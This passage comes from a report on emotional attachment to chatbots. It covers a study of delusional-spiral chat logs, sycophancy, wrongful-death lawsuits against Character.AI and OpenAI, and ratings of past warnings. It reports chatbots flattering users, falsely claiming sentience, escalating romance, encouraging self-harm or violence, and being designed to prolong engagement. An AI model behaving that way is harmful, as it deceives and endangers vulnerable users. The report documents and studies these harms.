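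JCOTS also describes a larger experiment that came closer to testing displacement. Researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Those who received uncritical affirmation found later dealings with other people more effortful and less satisfying. This is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, because the researchers decided which chatbot each person used.

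Strong attachment seems to be rare, but it still affects many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Few of them are likely to appear in statistics about companion apps. JCOTS cites a British survey in which 79% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and their preferred companion was ChatGPT.

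### 391,562 messages

The worst cases are hard to see in averages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had reported it. Many came from a support group. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 had died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

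Nobody could read that many messages closely, so the researchers proceeded in steps:

1. They read samples and drew up 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "chatbot claims to be sentient".
2. An LLM read each message with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted.
3. People labelled 560 of the messages without seeing the LLM's answers.
4. Two researchers checked every message that the LLM had marked as suicidal or violent.

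The LLM agreed with the majority of human labellers 77.9% of the time. Since guessing would have produced agreement about 49% of the time, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

κ = (0.779 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.57

where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The human labellers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61. For some labels the LLM did much worse. On whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the figure was 0.08, so results for that label mean very little.

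About half of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Some devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of a character. Both users and chatbots claimed that the AI was sentient, and such claims appeared in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

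Romantic messages also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. By XiaoIce's measure, these were among the most successful conversations in the collection. Moore and colleagues call the link with length a correlation, because someone in love will write more anyway.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to users who expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. In response to the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time. They also encouraged some users who talked of violence. The paper gives the share as a third in some places and 17% in another. One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he would kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted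 revenge, take it with her beside him.

The study can't show how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. It also didn't compare these users with people who use chatbots heavily and come to no harm. The logs do show that the chatbots took part in the delusions.

Constant agreement, which preference training tends to encourage, can mislead even a careful person. Suppose a user thinks that an idea has one chance in 1,000 of being right, and assumes that a chatbot agrees with true ideas twice as often as with false ones. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user should double the odds. After ten agreements they are

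(1 / 999) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.03

or slightly better than even. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, all ten agreements were worthless as evidence. Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Weizenbaum's phrase about delusional thinking in normal people, which was an exaggeration in 1976, fits this situation rather well.

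### Acting without proof of cause

JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. The technology is new and keeps changing, and researchers can't easily separate its effects from those of people's circumstances. The commission nevertheless recommended legislation, citing social media, where scientists still disagree about cause and effect after many years and companies' voluntary measures have done little to prevent harm.

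Its proposals are close to being the guideline on engagement that nobody in the industry wrote before 2022. They include:

- a summary of how long the user has spent, shown at the end of each session
- an exit that is no harder than staying
- default settings with limited flattery and no romantic or sexual conversation, which adults with an account could change
- a reminder every two hours to take a break

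One of the Virginia bills that the commission studied would have gone further by requiring operators to detect users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. The commission admits that these measures are mostly untested. The exit rule seems the safest choice, because De Freitas and colleagues have shown that obstacles to leaving a conversation keep users chatting, and hardly anyone would miss those obstacles.

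### Lawsuits over deaths

Courts have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death. For that, the conversation itself, which the company usually has on file, matters more than the average effect on thousands of people. The claims in these suits are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

| Who died | Chatbot | What the family or estate alleges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
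| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | A character he loved drew him away from his family and failed to protect him | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | It became his confidant and helped him plan his suicide | Pending in San Francisco |
| Suzanne Adams, killed by her son, who then killed himself | ChatGPT | It confirmed his belief that she was spying on him | Two suits pending, one in San Francisco |
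| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | It convinced him that life was suffering | Filed in San Francisco in October 2026 |

Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida in October 2024. The companies argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s later that year. The case ended in a settlement that covered several families, so no jury will decide whether the app caused Setzer's death. States have since sued Character.AI too, including Kentucky in January 2026 and Pennsylvania in May.

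Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, and said that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. The same day, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards, which acknowledged that they can become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer that November, the company denied responsibility, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

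In February 2026, a court in San Francisco coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, under one judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises their claims, which include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that lists the deaths of two teenagers, aged 16 and 17, and three adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. The group also includes the Adams case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI has failed to stop a second suit over the same killing.

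By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families' lawyers say the company designed it to favour emotional intimacy over safety.

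The most recent death in the group would have been hard to foresee from a list of risky subjects. Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that it led him unprompted into philosophical conversations. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for dangerous topics would probably not flag either word.

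State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. The states also cite the flattery and imitated emotion of some of its models as evidence that it set out to build dependency. None of this litigation has yet produced a verdict on whether a general chatbot's design caused a death.

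### Grades for Weizenbaum and for the industry

Lead times for attachment end in March 2023, when a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing climate change with Eliza, a chatbot persona on the app Chai.

Weizenbaum's warning is rated "partly foreseen", as a research warning, with a lead time of 47 years from his book. He named the harm and correctly traced it to people's readiness to see understanding in a program that only handles words. His remedies were weaker. Explaining how the program worked did not deter his own secretary. His rule against replacing people in roles that involve understanding and love would have ruled out companion apps, along with any good they do for people who have nobody to talk to. But the rule would not have stopped ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant and which Raine and Habib first used for schoolwork.

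This report rates Microsoft's ten guidelines and the Forum's framework "missed". It rates the design advice in the XiaoIce paper "reversed", with a lead time of about four years, because the paper recommended aiming for emotional connection and measuring success by how long conversations lasted. The "reversed" rating is based mainly on the aim, since nobody has proved that long conversations cause dependence. An engineer who followed the paper would have tried to make users attached to the bot without being told to check whether the attachment was good for them.

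This report rates the IEEE's recommendations "partly foreseen", with a lead time of four years. The IEEE identified both isolation and attachment as risks, and was right that makers should design against isolation. But the notice about side effects that it recommended will not do much for someone who already knows the companion is a machine. The research warnings from Turkle, and from Dinan and colleagues, get the same rating, with lead times of twelve years and less than two years respectively. Both warned that a chatbot might replace human company, but without offering a remedy that a builder could have put into a product.
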